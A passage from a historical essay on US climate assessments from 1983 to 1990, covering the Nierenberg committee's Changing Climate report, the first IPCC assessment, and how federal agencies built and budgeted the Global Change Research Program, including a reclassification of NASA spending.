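Schelling doubted that anyone could say much about the harm, because the changes would arrive over fifty or a hundred years, when the world and its problems might be very different. He therefore gave adaptation as much attention as prevention. He considered which coasts engineers could protect and whether people would move, and he warned against assuming that burning less fossil fuel must be the solution because fossil fuels caused the problem. Leonard Machta, a committee member who worked on the carbon cycle, worried that the chapter would raise more questions with Congress than it settled. Colleagues reassured him that it would discuss policy options without recommending any.

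The other chapters were also less alarming than much of the earlier work. Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimeters in a century, whereas earlier studies had estimated 144 to 217. Experts at a workshop he chaired had thought it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years. Waggoner saw no harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, except perhaps a shortage of water for irrigation. However, the official description of the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* also mentions unlikely but costly effects, and the committee wrote in its summary, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

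Nierenberg summed up the attitude as concern but not panic. The committee called for a larger research effort, including work on alternative fuels, and recommended no near-term change in energy policy. It also suggested that it might be easier to start with greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Its members had already agreed at a meeting in March 1982 that talk of preventing the warming was premature.

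Another report helps explain that conclusion. Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared in October 1983, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, which had much more alarming numbers. The EPA staff forecast warming of 2°C by about 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100, with a sea level rise of 48 to 380 centimeters. But like *Changing Climate*, their report recommended research, along with preparation for a warmer climate. The staff thought only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would work, reducing the warming from 5°C to 3.5°C, but they considered such a ban economically and politically impossible.

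So two groups with very different forecasts agreed on what to do next. They agreed at least as much because there were no acceptable alternatives to coal as because the science was uncertain, and better climate models alone would not have changed that. The Reagan administration, which disliked the EPA report, nevertheless cited *Changing Climate* as evidence that the EPA report was exaggerated.

### Looking for the warming in 1983

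Weller's panel had to decide what evidence would reveal a warming caused by carbon dioxide, and whether that evidence already existed. The panel thought several measurements together would be more reliable than any single one, but only the temperature record was long enough to use. Temperatures had risen and fallen over the previous century for reasons nobody could adequately explain, and the panel did not believe the record yet confirmed any warming due to carbon dioxide.

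It then worked backward from the modest warming observed so far to estimate climate sensitivity. The result depended on the preindustrial carbon dioxide level, which was uncertain. If that level was near 300 parts per million, the sensitivity could be as high as 4.5°C. If it was well below 300 and nothing else had affected the warming, the sensitivity had to be less than about 3°C.

Warming depends on the proportional rise in carbon dioxide, so the estimate of sensitivity depends on the starting concentration. The air held about 340 parts per million in the early 1980s. If the concentration started at 300, it had risen roughly 18 percent of the way to a doubling on the logarithmic scale that matters for heating. If it started at 265, the lowest figure Machta considered likely, it had risen about 36 percent of the way. The same observed warming would then be the result of twice as much heating,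 which implies half the sensitivity.

The committee used this result in its synthesis to argue that warming in the lower part of the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C was more probable. The inference was reasonable, but it assumed that nothing else had been cooling the Earth, and sulfur pollution from burning coal and oil had been cooling it.

### Did the chairman play down the danger?

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), accuse Nierenberg of deliberately weakening the report. They argue that by 1980 scientists were approaching a consensus that governments should act to limit carbon dioxide. In their account, Nierenberg, as chairman, thought people would easily adapt, sided with the economists and wrote a synthesis that hid the physical scientists' concerns. They also suggest that politics influenced him, since he was a conservative who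 had served on Reagan's transition team. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later became a prominent critic of the case for cutting emissions, so historians understandably looked for the same attitude in the 1983 report.

Nierenberg and colleagues replied in 2010. They have an obvious interest in the matter, since two of them are the chairman's children and the third is his son-in-law. But their case relies mostly on minutes, letters and reviews in the Scripps archives, which other historians can check.

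The political part of the accusation is its weakest. The Academy's Climate Research Board first asked Nierenberg to lead its carbon dioxide work in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election, and appointed him to chair the full committee in September 1980, while Carter was still president. Congress had also asked for an assessment of the economic effects, so he had a reason to bring in economists other than to dilute the physics.

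The text of the detection chapter shows that the preference for the lower half of the temperature range came from Weller's panel, although Oreskes and colleagues also believe that Nierenberg inserted it without evidence. On sea level, the synthesis warned more strongly than Revelle's chapter, adding that a rise of even 70 centimeters could cause erosion, worse storm surges and salt in groundwater.

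The peer reviews are more mixed. Oreskes and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it". Weinberg was a longtime advocate of nuclear power and wanted a prominent paragraph on it. But the committee received more than twenty reviews, and most reviewers were satisfied. The other strong critic complained that the committee had missed a chance to calm the extreme fears in the press and Congress. Nobody has found the exact draft the reviewers read or the committee's reply to them, so we cannot tell how much the criticism changed the text.

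Nierenberg wrote in the preface that the members wholeheartedly endorsed the general conclusions and that no major dissents had emerged. In 2007 Perry told Oreskes in an email that he would never have let the report go forward over an explicit objection. He was recalling events from twenty-four years earlier, but Oreskes and colleagues do not seem to have found a committee member who objected at the time, even though some members were willing to disagree. Woodwell, for example, had argued with his colleagues about forests for months.

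Some of the defense is less convincing. Nierenberg and colleagues argue that the chapters could hardly have conflicted because each covered a different topic, but chapters on rising seas and human welfare can easily suggest different degrees of urgency. They also point out that the first thirteen of the summary's twenty-one paragraphs are purely scientific. That count doesn't measure emphasis, because readers in Washington were likely to look for the recommendations.

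On this evidence, Nierenberg very probably did not impose conclusions on an unwilling committee. A milder criticism is harder to dismiss. When the members agreed that policy was premature, they were judging how much risk was acceptable as well as the physics, and they left the chapter most relevant to acceptable risk to one economist who had already reached the same conclusion in 1980. Other capable people might have weighed the same findings differently, as Woodwell had on synthetic fuels.

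### From Villach to a panel of governments

In 1980 an international meeting of scientists in Villach decided that it was too early to plan any control of carbon dioxide. When scientists met there again in October 1985, they urged governments to start considering policy, including a possible treaty.

Much of the difference was due to gases other than carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans also trap heat. The scientists at the 1985 meeting calculated that all the greenhouse gases together might have the same effect as doubled carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s. Nordhaus and Yohe had estimated when carbon dioxide alone would double, so the two results were consistent. But a policymaker who had taken 2070 as the date of the problem now had several decades less. The committee knew of the other gases, because Machta had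 reviewed them in *Changing Climate*, but the headline date did not account for them.

The scientists at Villach attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, which had helped organize the meeting, then supported a small advisory group of experts to continue the work. According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins, the American government was divided over what to do next. The EPA and the State Department were open to a treaty, while the Department of Energy distrusted the Villach conclusions and wanted official experts to examine the science. An assessment run by governments suited both sides because it would give the findings more weight and keep independent scientists from setting the terms of a negotiation without the officials who would have to carry it out.

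The two United Nations bodies set up the IPCC in 1988. Planning had begun before that year's hot summer. AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) says that a few outspoken scientists made the public fully aware of the problem that summer. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, had served on Charney's panel and edited the scientific study behind the Villach statement.

The IPCC assigned the science to Working Group I, the effects on nature and society to Working Group II, and the possible responses to Working Group III. Working Group I's volume, *Climate Change*, appeared in 1990. In the foreword, the group's chairman, John Houghton, wrote that 170 scientists from 25 countries had contributed and another 200 had reviewed the draft. He acknowledged that a minority of opinions could not be accommodated.

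At the IPCC, unlike on Charney's panel, modelers helped judge their own models. Syukuro Manabe, for example, co-wrote the chapter on how much the climate would eventually change. With hundreds of contributors, it would have been hard to leave out the people who knew the models best, but including them meant relying more on reviewers to catch any shared bias.

The summary for policymakers went through a separate process. The lead authors discussed a first draft in Edinburgh in February 1990. Government-nominated experts and other scientists then reviewed a second draft. In May, delegates meeting at Windsor, England, agreed on the final text with the lead authors present.

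### Four degrees of confidence

Working Group I began the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* by sorting its findings according to how sure it was of them:

- It was certain that a natural greenhouse effect keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be, that human activities were substantially increasing the greenhouse gases, and that this would warm the surface further.
- It calculated with confidence that carbon dioxide had caused over half of the added greenhouse effect. To hold carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration, people would have to cut their emissions immediately by more than 60 percent.
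- It predicted from current models that, with few or no steps to limit emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade in the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. That meant about 1°C above the 1990 level by 2025 and 3°C before 2100. The sea would rise by about 65 centimeters by 2100, close to Revelle's figure.
- It judged that the world had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the past hundred years.

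Someone who doubted the models could reject the third item but would still have to accept the first two. This improved on the Charney report, which used a single range to cover both well-tested radiation physics and guesses about clouds.

The working group kept the old range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C. It said that scientists were reluctant to choose a single value, but a projection required one, so it chose 2.5°C. Most model results were close to 4°C, but newer treatments of clouds gave lower values. The temperature record also pointed to the lower half of the range, as Weller's panel had found in 1983. The IPCC's 2021 estimate of 3°C suggests that both groups leaned slightly too low.

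The warming range of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade was narrower than the real uncertainty. It covered uncertainty in how the climate would respond, but not in how emissions would turn into concentrations, where the models differed by almost a factor of two for carbon dioxide by 2070. It also assumed a single path of emissions. Working Group III supplied four paths, from "Business-as-Usual" to strict controls, without stating how likely each was. Nordhaus and Yohe had criticized this kind of scenario seven years earlier.

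The world has warmed by somewhat more than 0.2°C per decade since 1990, within the range but below the best estimate. One reason is that governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, so emissions did not follow the Business-as-Usual path.

### Still no clear detection in 1990

The evidence of warming was much better in 1990 than in 1983. The five warmest years on record had all been in the 1980s. One set of land measurements and two sets of ocean measurements showed similar warming, and mountain glaciers were retreating. Working Group I calculated that growing cities had distorted the temperature record by less than 0.05°C, and it had little doubt that the world had warmed.

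The cause of the warming was less certain. The warming was about as large as the models predicted, but also about as large as natural variation could produce. Natural variation might account for most of it, or might be hiding a larger human effect. The geographic pattern did not help much in identifying the cause, because the models predicted faster warming over land than over the oceans and in the north than in the south, and neither had appeared. The working group concluded that unequivocal detection of a human effect was "not likely for a decade or more", and that by then the world would have committed itself to considerably more warming.

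Its figures also show why the temperature record was a poor guide to how severe warming would become. The ocean delays warming more if the climate is more sensitive. At any given time, about 80 percent of the warming already committed to would have appeared if the sensitivity were 1.5°C, but only about 50 percent if it were 4.5°C. The more sensitive climate would eventually warm three times as much, but the measurable warming would be less than twice as large (4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, against 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Natural variation could easily obscure the warming that had appeared.

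The forecast about detection was fairly good. In 1995 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* stated that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". This came less than a decade after the forecast, but it was a much weaker claim than unequivocal detection. The IPCC did not call human influence on the warming unequivocal until 2021, so a government that waited for that conclusion before funding research would have waited thirty-one years.

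### Who approves the text, and whether to include the costs

The Reagan administration had no part in writing the Academy's *Changing Climate*. It could cite the report against the EPA, and could have ignored it if the conclusions had been less convenient. Governments find it more awkward to dismiss a text that their own delegates have agreed to, though agreeing to the IPCC's report committed them only to a limited extent. The IPCC stated in its 1990 overview that the report reflected experts' technical assessment rather than government positions, particularly those of governments that could not take part in all the working groups.

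A drawback of government approval is that delegates may insist on weaker wording. They don't seem to have weakened the 1990 summary much, since few governments can have welcomed its sentence about cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60 percent. But the final text alone doesn't show what delegates removed at Windsor. Approval also takes time and many meetings. The IPCC finished its full report in August 1990, nearly two years after its founding. The Academy's committee took about as long once it had funding, so approval slowed the IPCC less than one might expect.

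Nierenberg's committee combined physics and economics in one volume with one synthesis. It gave readers odds for when carbon dioxide would double and a test of carbon taxes, which a senator could use. But the combination made it hard to tell whether "premature" was a conclusion about the climate or about economics, and historians were still arguing over it 25 years later. The IPCC kept the subjects in separate reports, so a government could accept Working Group I's account of the warming while rejecting every policy that Working Group III discussed. Separate reports were probably better for justifying research, because people can agree that a problem deserves study without agreeing on how to solve it.

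In the first IPCC assessment, Working Group I named clouds, oceans, the carbon cycle and polar ice as the main gaps in knowledge and was confident that research could narrow them. But it stated that its summary was not "a plan for a new research programme", and the assessment gave officials no list of projects to fund.

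## Turning a finding into a research plan

By the time the IPCC finished its first assessment, US agencies had a ranked list of research priorities, with clouds first in the list's climate section. Scientists and officials had worked toward that list through most of the 1980s, while an earlier attempt to coordinate climate research was failing to change what the agencies asked for.

### The National Climate Program

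Congress passed the National Climate Program Act in 1978 to create a comprehensive, coordinated climate program, and set up an office to run it across the agencies. The NRC published a strategy for the program in 1979, the first of several advisory reports.

The program lacked control over agency budgets. The National Academies held a workshop on it at Woods Hole in July 1985 and published the results the next year. According to the National Research Council's later summary of that review, the Act's budget mechanism did little to produce an integrated program, because each department could submit its budget independently and often did. An agency that preferred other work could therefore leave the office's plan out of its budget request.

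A better program therefore needed a list of work that the agencies wanted to adopt, and a way to get it into their budget requests. NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the NSF had been developing parallel programs on global change. In 1987, according to a 1999 National Academies history, the three wrote jointly to the director of OMB and proposed presenting their budgets together. By then they also shared much of a scientific agenda, which they had taken from a series of planning studies.

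### From carbon dioxide to the whole Earth

The subject had begun to widen in the 1970s, when Roger Revelle chaired workshops for the Department of Energy on the consequences of burning fossil fuels. The participants wanted research on ecosystems and human behavior as well as the carbon cycle. In 1982 Richard Goody, who had served on Charney's panel, led a NASA workshop on what keeps the Earth habitable. Its participants concluded that over long periods the ocean, the atmosphere and living things work as a single system, and that studying it would take decades of global observation.

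An NRC workshop explained in 1983 that the sciences could not each go at their own pace and treat the others' findings as fixed, because the air, the oceans and living things affect one another. For example, warming may thaw Arctic permafrost and release methane, which traps more heat. A climate modeler cannot calculate that effect without help from people who study soils and tundra.

A committee led by the solar astronomer John Eddy wrote the first full planning study, the National Research Council's *Global change in the geosphere-biosphere* (1986). The study concerned the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, which the International Council of Scientific Unions launched that year. The committee argued that people needed to judge the consequences of their activities against the background of natural change. It proposed new observations of the Earth as a planet, studies of how its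 parts interact, models that couple those parts, and tests for the models. These proposals were sensible but too general for an official to estimate their cost.

NASA's Earth System Sciences Committee, which started work under Francis Bretherton in November 1983, gave more specific advice. It published an overview, *Earth System Science*, in 1986 and a longer report two years later. The committee wanted a new discipline that would describe how the parts of the Earth evolved, how they function together and how they will probably change. It also recommended an Earth Observing System to take measurements from satellites and the ground over many years. The committee also addressed its advice to NOAA and the NSF, which both used its framework to plan their own research.

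The third study was the National Research Council's *Toward an understanding of global change*, published in 1988 by the Academy's new Committee on Global Change. The committee wrote that nobody could meaningfully predict any single long-term environmental change without understanding the Earth as a whole. It thought scientists had only just become able to attempt this, and compared satellites and supercomputers to the telescope and the microscope. Its language was stronger than that of the climate assessments. According to the National Academies' introduction to the report, the changes together could, in the worst case, threaten the planet's life-support system.

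The members chose their priorities by looking for critical gaps that existing programs were not filling, and recommended only a limited number of early projects. A 1990 sequel, *Research Strategies for the U.S. Global Change Research Program*, had five focused studies:

- the Earth's past, and models of it
- the human sources of global change
- how water, energy and vegetation interact
- the movement of gases and nutrients on land
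- the chemistry and biology of the ocean

The 1988 committee also explained what kinds of work a program would have to fund. A model of the Earth represents quantities such as ocean temperature and includes rules for how each one changes. The committee distinguished between process studies, which improve the rules, and long-term measurements, which track the quantities, in the report's chapter *Supporting Needs for Program Development*. A process study can be local and end after a few years, but the measurements must cover the globe for decades. Researchers must also document them well enough that someone twenty years later can tell whether a change in the data is real or was caused by a change of instrument.

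Long-term measurements are awkward to request from a budget office because they cost money every year and most of their value comes later. The committee nevertheless recommended continued planning for an Earth Observing System in the mid-1990s and perhaps half a dozen international research centers in places like the tundra and the tropics. It admitted that it had not yet reviewed the list of possible measurements in detail, and that satellites could not yet measure rainfall, soil moisture or winds.

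### Who gained, and what it cost

Research on carbon dioxide alone would have mainly employed climate modelers, oceanographers and carbon cycle specialists. The wider subject of global change brought in ecologists, atmospheric chemists, geologists, solar physicists and some social scientists. It also gave the Geological Survey and the Department of Agriculture an obvious role. NASA gained the most, because only satellites can observe the whole planet. Under the proposal for fiscal 1991, it would receive almost two-thirds of the funding for the focused program.

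Several agencies had promoted this outcome. By the mid-1980s some of them had suggested research programs of their own, according to the National Institute for Global Environmental Change's *The US government and global environmental change research*, a history of how the Committee on Earth Sciences began. Global warming was only part of the research subject, but the history describes it as the main new problem that made such ambitious research seem necessary.

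Six agencies sponsored the National Research Council's 1988 report: the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense, NASA, the NSF, NOAA and the Geological Survey. All but the Department of Defense were soon doing the program's focused research. A committee with six sponsors has little incentive to tell any of them that research in its field can wait. Still, it is natural for agencies to seek advice about research, and their sponsorship is no reason to think the science was wrong.

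The best argument for breadth was the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists had studied ozone for years and expected slow losses. They missed the sudden ones because their models included reactions between gases but not those on particles in ice clouds. The 1988 committee cited this as a warning that models can omit an important process. Once researchers knew what to look for, they explained the hole within a few years, largely because others had been measuring ozone and studying its chemistry for decades. A program limited to the known problem would probably be slower to notice unexpected ones.

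The committee's general claim was too strong. Charney's panel had ignored most of the Earth system and still made a useful prediction about one long-term change, by assuming a doubling of carbon dioxide. And if everything affects everything else, knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between research on clouds and research on coral reefs. In 1999 the National Academies concluded that the program needed to be "revitalized" and to focus its money on the main unanswered questions. The same committee also warned that scientists who take too narrow a view are likely to miss serious dangers.

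### Four questions and a ranking

The Committee on Earth Sciences organized its January 1989 strategy around four questions: what forces start global change, how the Earth responds to them, how the environment has changed in the past, and how well scientists can predict future changes. These questions cover almost any research on the Earth, so they were little help in choosing what to study.

The seven science elements divided the work by subject, and it is not clear who devised them. The Committee on Earth Sciences shared the credit with the Academy's Committee on Global Change, but the National Academies' 1988 report attributes them to the Committee on Earth Sciences and cites a paper for one of its meetings that June. Each body cited the other as its authority, so the elements seem more like a joint product than advice the government accepted.

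The ranking came later in 1989, as the agencies prepared their first detailed research plan, and they used it again for fiscal 1991. At the top were strategic priorities, such as supporting an international effort and sharing its cost. Below them came priorities that applied to every element: observations and data, studies of controlling processes, and models. The third level ranked the scientific topics. The Committee on Earth Sciences put the elements in this order, highest first:

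| Science element | First topic on its list | One of its questions for fiscal 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and water | The role of clouds | How do the oceans store and move heat? |
| Chemical cycles | Exchange of trace gases between living things, air and ocean | How much fossil fuel carbon dioxide do the oceans and the land absorb? |
| Ecosystems | Long-term measurements of ecosystems | Which ecosystems are most sensitive to change? |
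| The Earth's past | Past climates | How fast did ecosystems adapt to abrupt changes? |
| Human interactions | Building databases | What data would measure human influence? |
| Solid Earth | Coastal erosion | How do coasts respond to a higher sea level? |
| The sun | Monitoring ultraviolet light | How does the sun's output vary? |

The ranking narrowed the program somewhat. In January 1989 the committee counted earthquakes as global change. A year later it left them out of its priorities for the solid Earth, and most of what remained had some connection to climate or sea level. Volcanoes stayed on the list, partly because large eruptions can briefly cool the planet. But the committee insisted on progress in all seven elements at once, so low-ranked elements still received money, though less of it.

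The low rank of human interactions is the hardest to defend. Nordhaus and Yohe had found that economic behavior contributed more uncertainty than the fate of emitted carbon, yet the agencies ranked the chemical cycles second and human interactions fifth. Uncertainty about people is hard to reduce, which might justify a low rank, but the committee didn't give that reason, and its first question about people was still what data to collect.

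The committee also said what results it expected and when: forecasts 30 to 60 days ahead within three to five years, quarterly forecasts of the next year or two within about ten years, and predictions for ten to twenty years ahead during the 1990s. A budget office could later check whether these had been delivered. The committee did not list a narrower range for climate sensitivity, the number at the center of the assessments.

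### Seven tests for a proposal

A ranked topic is still not something an agency can buy. To choose projects, the committee applied seven tests:

- **Relevance:** the work had to serve the program's goal and help to observe, understand or predict global change.
- **Scientific merit:** it had to be sound, of high priority, and the product of a documented process of scientific planning and review.
- **Readiness:** its planning had to be mature.
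- **Linkages:** it should have connections to other agencies and to national or international programs.
- **Cost:** the money had to be adequate and a fair share of the total, and the committee considered how far the agency had examined the long-term expense.
- **Existing work:** the best current programs came before new ones.
- **Agency approval:** the agency's own policy officials had to support the proposal.

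The planning studies helped agencies meet the merit test. An agency could cite an Academy report's recommendation to show that a documented scientific process supported its project, so the report could help the project get into the budget even if nobody at OMB had read it.

Readiness favored projects that engineers had been designing for years, such as the Earth Observing System. The requirement for agency approval shut out work that no agency wanted, which may be one reason research on human interactions remained so limited. The National Research Council's *Global Environmental Change* (1992) discussed creating a new organization for research on people and the environment that existing agencies were unlikely to address systematically. The Committee on Earth Sciences had deliberately avoided naming lead agencies, so none of the seven agencies was responsible for filling this gap.

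In 1990 two NRC panels reviewed the plan for fiscal 1991. The National Academies reported that the ranking was consistent with the program's goals and the scientific consensus in the field, but that human interactions needed a better definition and more money. The plan was weighted toward observations, mainly because satellites are expensive, and the reviewers wanted more modeling and process studies as the program grew. They suggested building each element from scratch to discourage agencies from relabeling old projects that had little connection to the goals.

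The panels' endorsement of the ranking should not count for much, because they worked under the Academy's Committee on Global Change, which had helped develop the science elements. The panel on the overall program also had little material to review. According to the National Academies, it worked from the short January 1990 overview and one-page project descriptions, and therefore kept to general concerns. The criticisms are more persuasive, since the panels had no obvious motive for making them.

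### Clouds, from uncertainty to purchase

Clouds had been the weakest part of Charney's estimate, and his formula shows how much depended on them. The panel's likely value for λ was 1.7, meaning that the Earth sheds an extra 1.7 watts per square meter for each degree of warming. At that value, doubling carbon dioxide produces 2.4°C of warming. If changes in clouds hold in another 0.7 watts per degree, λ falls to 1.0 and the warming is 4°C. If they instead shed another 0.7 watts per degree, λ rises to 2.4 and the warming is only 1.7°C. Clouds alone therefore account for most of the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C.

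The Committee on Earth Sciences ranked clouds first among climate research topics because, it said, there was little disagreement that climate models could not simulate them accurately. It warned that a change of a few percent in the amount or type of cloud could greatly strengthen or counteract the effect of greenhouse gases. By the Charney panel's figures, a 5 percent increase in clouds at every level would cancel half the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide.

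The committee then listed what researchers needed to know about clouds: where they are, how they reflect sunlight and trap heat, and how they respond when the climate changes. Two existing projects supplied some of this information. NASA's Earth Radiation Budget Experiment measured the sunlight and heat leaving the planet, and the International Satellite Cloud Climatology Project mapped clouds with data from weather satellites. For fiscal 1991 the committee proposed two large additions, NASA's Earth Observing System and the Department of Energy's Atmospheric Radiation Measurements program. The Department of Energy program would study clouds and radiation from the ground.

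Researchers can't tell how clouds will behave in a warmer world just by measuring today's clouds. They have to observe how clouds vary with temperature and moisture, and check whether the models reproduce those variations. Clouds also change quickly, so instruments that pass overhead at different times may be measuring different clouds.

The National Academies' panel on the Earth Observing System agreed that several instruments had to observe clouds simultaneously, which required at least one large satellite. Engineers could divide the instruments among smaller satellites flying in close formation, but even those would need a rocket bigger than the Delta. The panel found a similar case for studying trace gases. It found no such case for NASA's second planned series of large satellites, because smaller ones could do the same work, perhaps sooner. The cloud problem was therefore a good argument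 for part of the system, but not for all of it.

NASA's advisers had recommended the satellites by 1986, before the Committee on Earth Sciences existed and three years before it ranked clouds first. The ranking gave NASA a strong scientific reason for a purchase it already wanted to make.

The timing was also poor, because NASA planned to launch the first of the satellites in 1998, and the panel saw a gap before then in measurements of the Earth's radiation budget, which research on clouds depends on. NASA planned to keep the series going for fifteen years. The panel advised that if money ran short, NASA should delay the large satellites before cutting the smaller missions due sooner. The first satellite, Terra, went up in December 1999. In 2021 the IPCC was confident that clouds amplify warming on balance, but it still ranked them as the largest source of uncertainty about the overall strength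 of climate feedbacks.

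## Putting seven agencies into one budget, and checking how much of the money was new

By late 1989 the agencies had a ranked list of research but still needed money for it. They had to submit a joint budget request, although some were rivals, and persuade OMB to accept it. The committee that achieved this had almost broken up at its first meeting.

### A disastrous first meeting

William Graham, the director of OSTP, signed the charter of the Committee on Earth Sciences on March 6, 1987. Under the charter, which the committee printed in its first budget report, members were to review the agencies' programs, make long-range plans and advise the White House. The stated purpose was to make federal research on the Earth more effective and productive, with no mention of enlarging it. The committee would expire at the end of 1990 unless Graham or his successor renewed it.

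Graham's first chairman for the committee was Tony Calio, the head of NOAA. According to *This far and no further*, the agencies' representatives refused to accept Calio as their leader, and OMB made clear that there would be no new money for the subject. Calio resigned as chairman and left government, so Graham had to decide whether to relaunch the committee.

Calio's job at NOAA probably counted against him, because NASA, NOAA and the NSF were all trying to lead the new field, and a chairman from one of them could have steered work toward his own agency. Graham kept the committee, and its next chairman was Dallas Peck, the director of the Geological Survey. The Survey spent only $5.3 million on focused research in 1989, the least of the seven agencies, so the others had less to fear from Peck. By January 1989 Calio's successor at NOAA, William Evans, was an ordinary member. The other members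 included Erich Bloch, the director of the NSF, and Joseph Wright, the director of OMB, who were senior enough to commit their agencies to a joint decision.

OMB's warning soon stopped applying. The first joint request came less than two years after Graham signed the charter and was 42 percent higher than the previous year's spending.

### What OMB and the agencies each gained

OMB wanted better use of the existing money, and a joint table helped. OMB's staff normally review each agency separately, so the person examining NASA's ocean satellites may not know that NOAA is planning similar measurements from ships. The committee put such proposals side by side. It also made the agencies settle some of their conflicts before OMB had to, and OMB's member on the committee could object to a project months before the formal request arrived.

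After the 1990 Act, OMB's director and the president's science adviser jointly issued instructions several months before each budget, setting out what OMB, OSTP, the agencies and the committee each had to do. The National Research Council concluded in 2010 that the program worked only when it engaged senior people in all of these offices. The National Academies said in 2017 that preparing the annual budget report had also helped the agencies coordinate.

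The agencies gained a better chance of a budget increase, because each project in the joint table had the support of six other agencies and OSTP, and the White House presented the table to Congress as a presidential initiative. The journalist Elizabeth Pennisi reported in *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* that global change grew faster than any other research project in the president's request for 1991. Requests for agencies with small programs rose especially fast, by 383 percent for NOAA and 229 percent for the Interior Department.

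Joining the shared budget also gave an agency an argument against cuts. Scientists need measurements from the ground and the sea to interpret what satellites record, so a cut to NOAA's buoys could make NASA's data less useful.

The same arrangement gave both the agencies and OMB a reason to count existing research. An agency could hope that an old program would grow faster if it was included in the joint budget, and OMB could show Congress a large program without much new money. This was not necessarily dishonest, because much of the existing research did belong there. But it makes the published totals a poor measure of new spending.

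### A small first request

In January 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences reported $133.9 million of focused research in fiscal 1989 and requested $190.5 million for 1990, with increases for all seven agencies. The NSF had the largest budget, $53.5 million, and the largest increase, $14.3 million, which came from the wider effort to double its support for universities. NASA was only fifth, with $21.5 million.

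Research made up 83 percent of the first joint budget request. The rest was for observations, data management and facilities, and the committee expected these shares to change significantly within several years. Part of NASA's money was for technology studies for the Earth Observing System, a set of expensive satellites that the committee described as under consideration for a later year.

### One fiscal year, two totals

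A year later, in its report with the 1991 budget, the Committee on Earth Sciences put the 1990 total at $659.3 million. The table compares the two counts, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 1989 | 1990, as requested in January 1989 | 1990, as restated in January 1990 | Difference between the two 1990 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 14.5 | 21.5 | 488.6 | +467.1 |
| NSF | 39.2 | 53.5 | 55.0 | +1.5 |
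| Energy | 20.2 | 27.2 | 50.0 | +22.8 |
| Agriculture | 18.3 | 22.7 | 21.2 | −1.5 |
| NOAA | 9.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | −2.0 |
| Interior | 5.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 | +3.0 |
| EPA | 27.4 | 35.3 | 13.2 | −22.1 |
| **Total** | **133.9** | **190.5** | **659.3** | **+468.8** |

The two 1990 figures differ partly because the first is a request, while the second takes account of what Congress did with that request. The committee had also reconsidered which programs were focused and which were contributing.

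NASA accounts for $467.1 million of the net change of $468.8 million. Increases and decreases at the other six agencies almost canceled out. Most of NASA's rise came from the transfer of existing programs, which the committee had acknowledged in its footnote, and not from Congress giving NASA 23 times what it asked for.

One of those programs was TOPEX/Poseidon, a satellite for measuring the height of the sea surface. In January 1989 the committee had named it as an example of work it was leaving out, but a year later it described the satellite as part of NASA's focused program. After the transfer NASA had only $24.7 million left in the contributing table, all of it for research on the solid Earth.

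The new definition was arguably better than the old one. TOPEX would observe ocean circulation, a high priority in the research plan, and it was odd to exclude it from the program's budget just because NASA had started it earlier. But because the definition changed, the difference between $190.5 million and $659.3 million does not mean that the government more than tripled its spending.

The committee correctly compared its 1991 request with the restated total, which gave an increase of 57 percent. The request was more than five times the original $190.5 million. The transfer made the program's growth look slower, because it added a large amount of NASA spending that was growing by only 35 percent, while the other six agencies together were asking for 119 percent more.

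It is harder to say how much new money the agencies received in 1990. The January 1989 report gave no dollar figures for contributing programs, so one cannot subtract the programs that moved. But the 1990 figures for four agencies (the NSF, Agriculture, NOAA and Interior) were nearly the same in both reports, which suggests that their definitions had not changed much. Their combined total rose from $71.8 million in 1989 to $107.5 million in 1990, an increase of about $36 million.

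Energy may have received some new money too. Its restated figure was $22.8 million above its request, but the committee did not say how much of this came from Congress and how much from reclassification. The 1990 increase outside NASA was therefore probably a few tens of millions of dollars.

### The research that dropped out

Some of the EPA's programs were dropped from the total as NASA's were added. The EPA had requested $35.3 million for 1990, including $16.4 million for research on human interactions. In the restated figures it had $13.2 million and nothing for human interactions, which accounts for about three-quarters of the decrease.

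It also accounts for nearly all of the decline in human interactions across the program, from $22.0 million to $4.8 million. In January 1989 the committee had said that roughly two-thirds of the research under this heading was policy studies rather than earth science, and that policy studies made up about 40 percent of the EPA's request, or $14 million. The committee most likely decided that policy studies did not belong in a research program. It did not list them as contributing research either, since the EPA's entry for human interactions in that table is also zero. The EPA may well have continued the work, but it no longer appeared in the joint budget.

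For 1991 the committee requested $15.0 million for human interactions and reported this as an increase of 212 percent, the largest for any science element, although it had requested $22.0 million under the same heading a year before. The EPA's request rose by 97 percent, to $26.0 million, which was less than its original request for 1990. Because the definitions differed, these comparisons do not show that the EPA had lost money, but they illustrate how a change of definition can produce a high growth rate from a small starting figure.

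The transfers also affected how closely the spending matched the committee's priorities. The research plan ranked human interactions above the solid Earth, but NASA brought in so many existing solid-Earth projects that the program's total for that area rose from $10.5 million to $57.4 million, twelve times the amount for human interactions. Counting the contributing programs reduces this imbalance, since the Interior Department alone had $65.1 million of contributing research on human interactions. Even so, NASA's existing projects shaped the balance of the focused budget in 1990 more than the committee's ranking did.

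### What Congress provided for 1991

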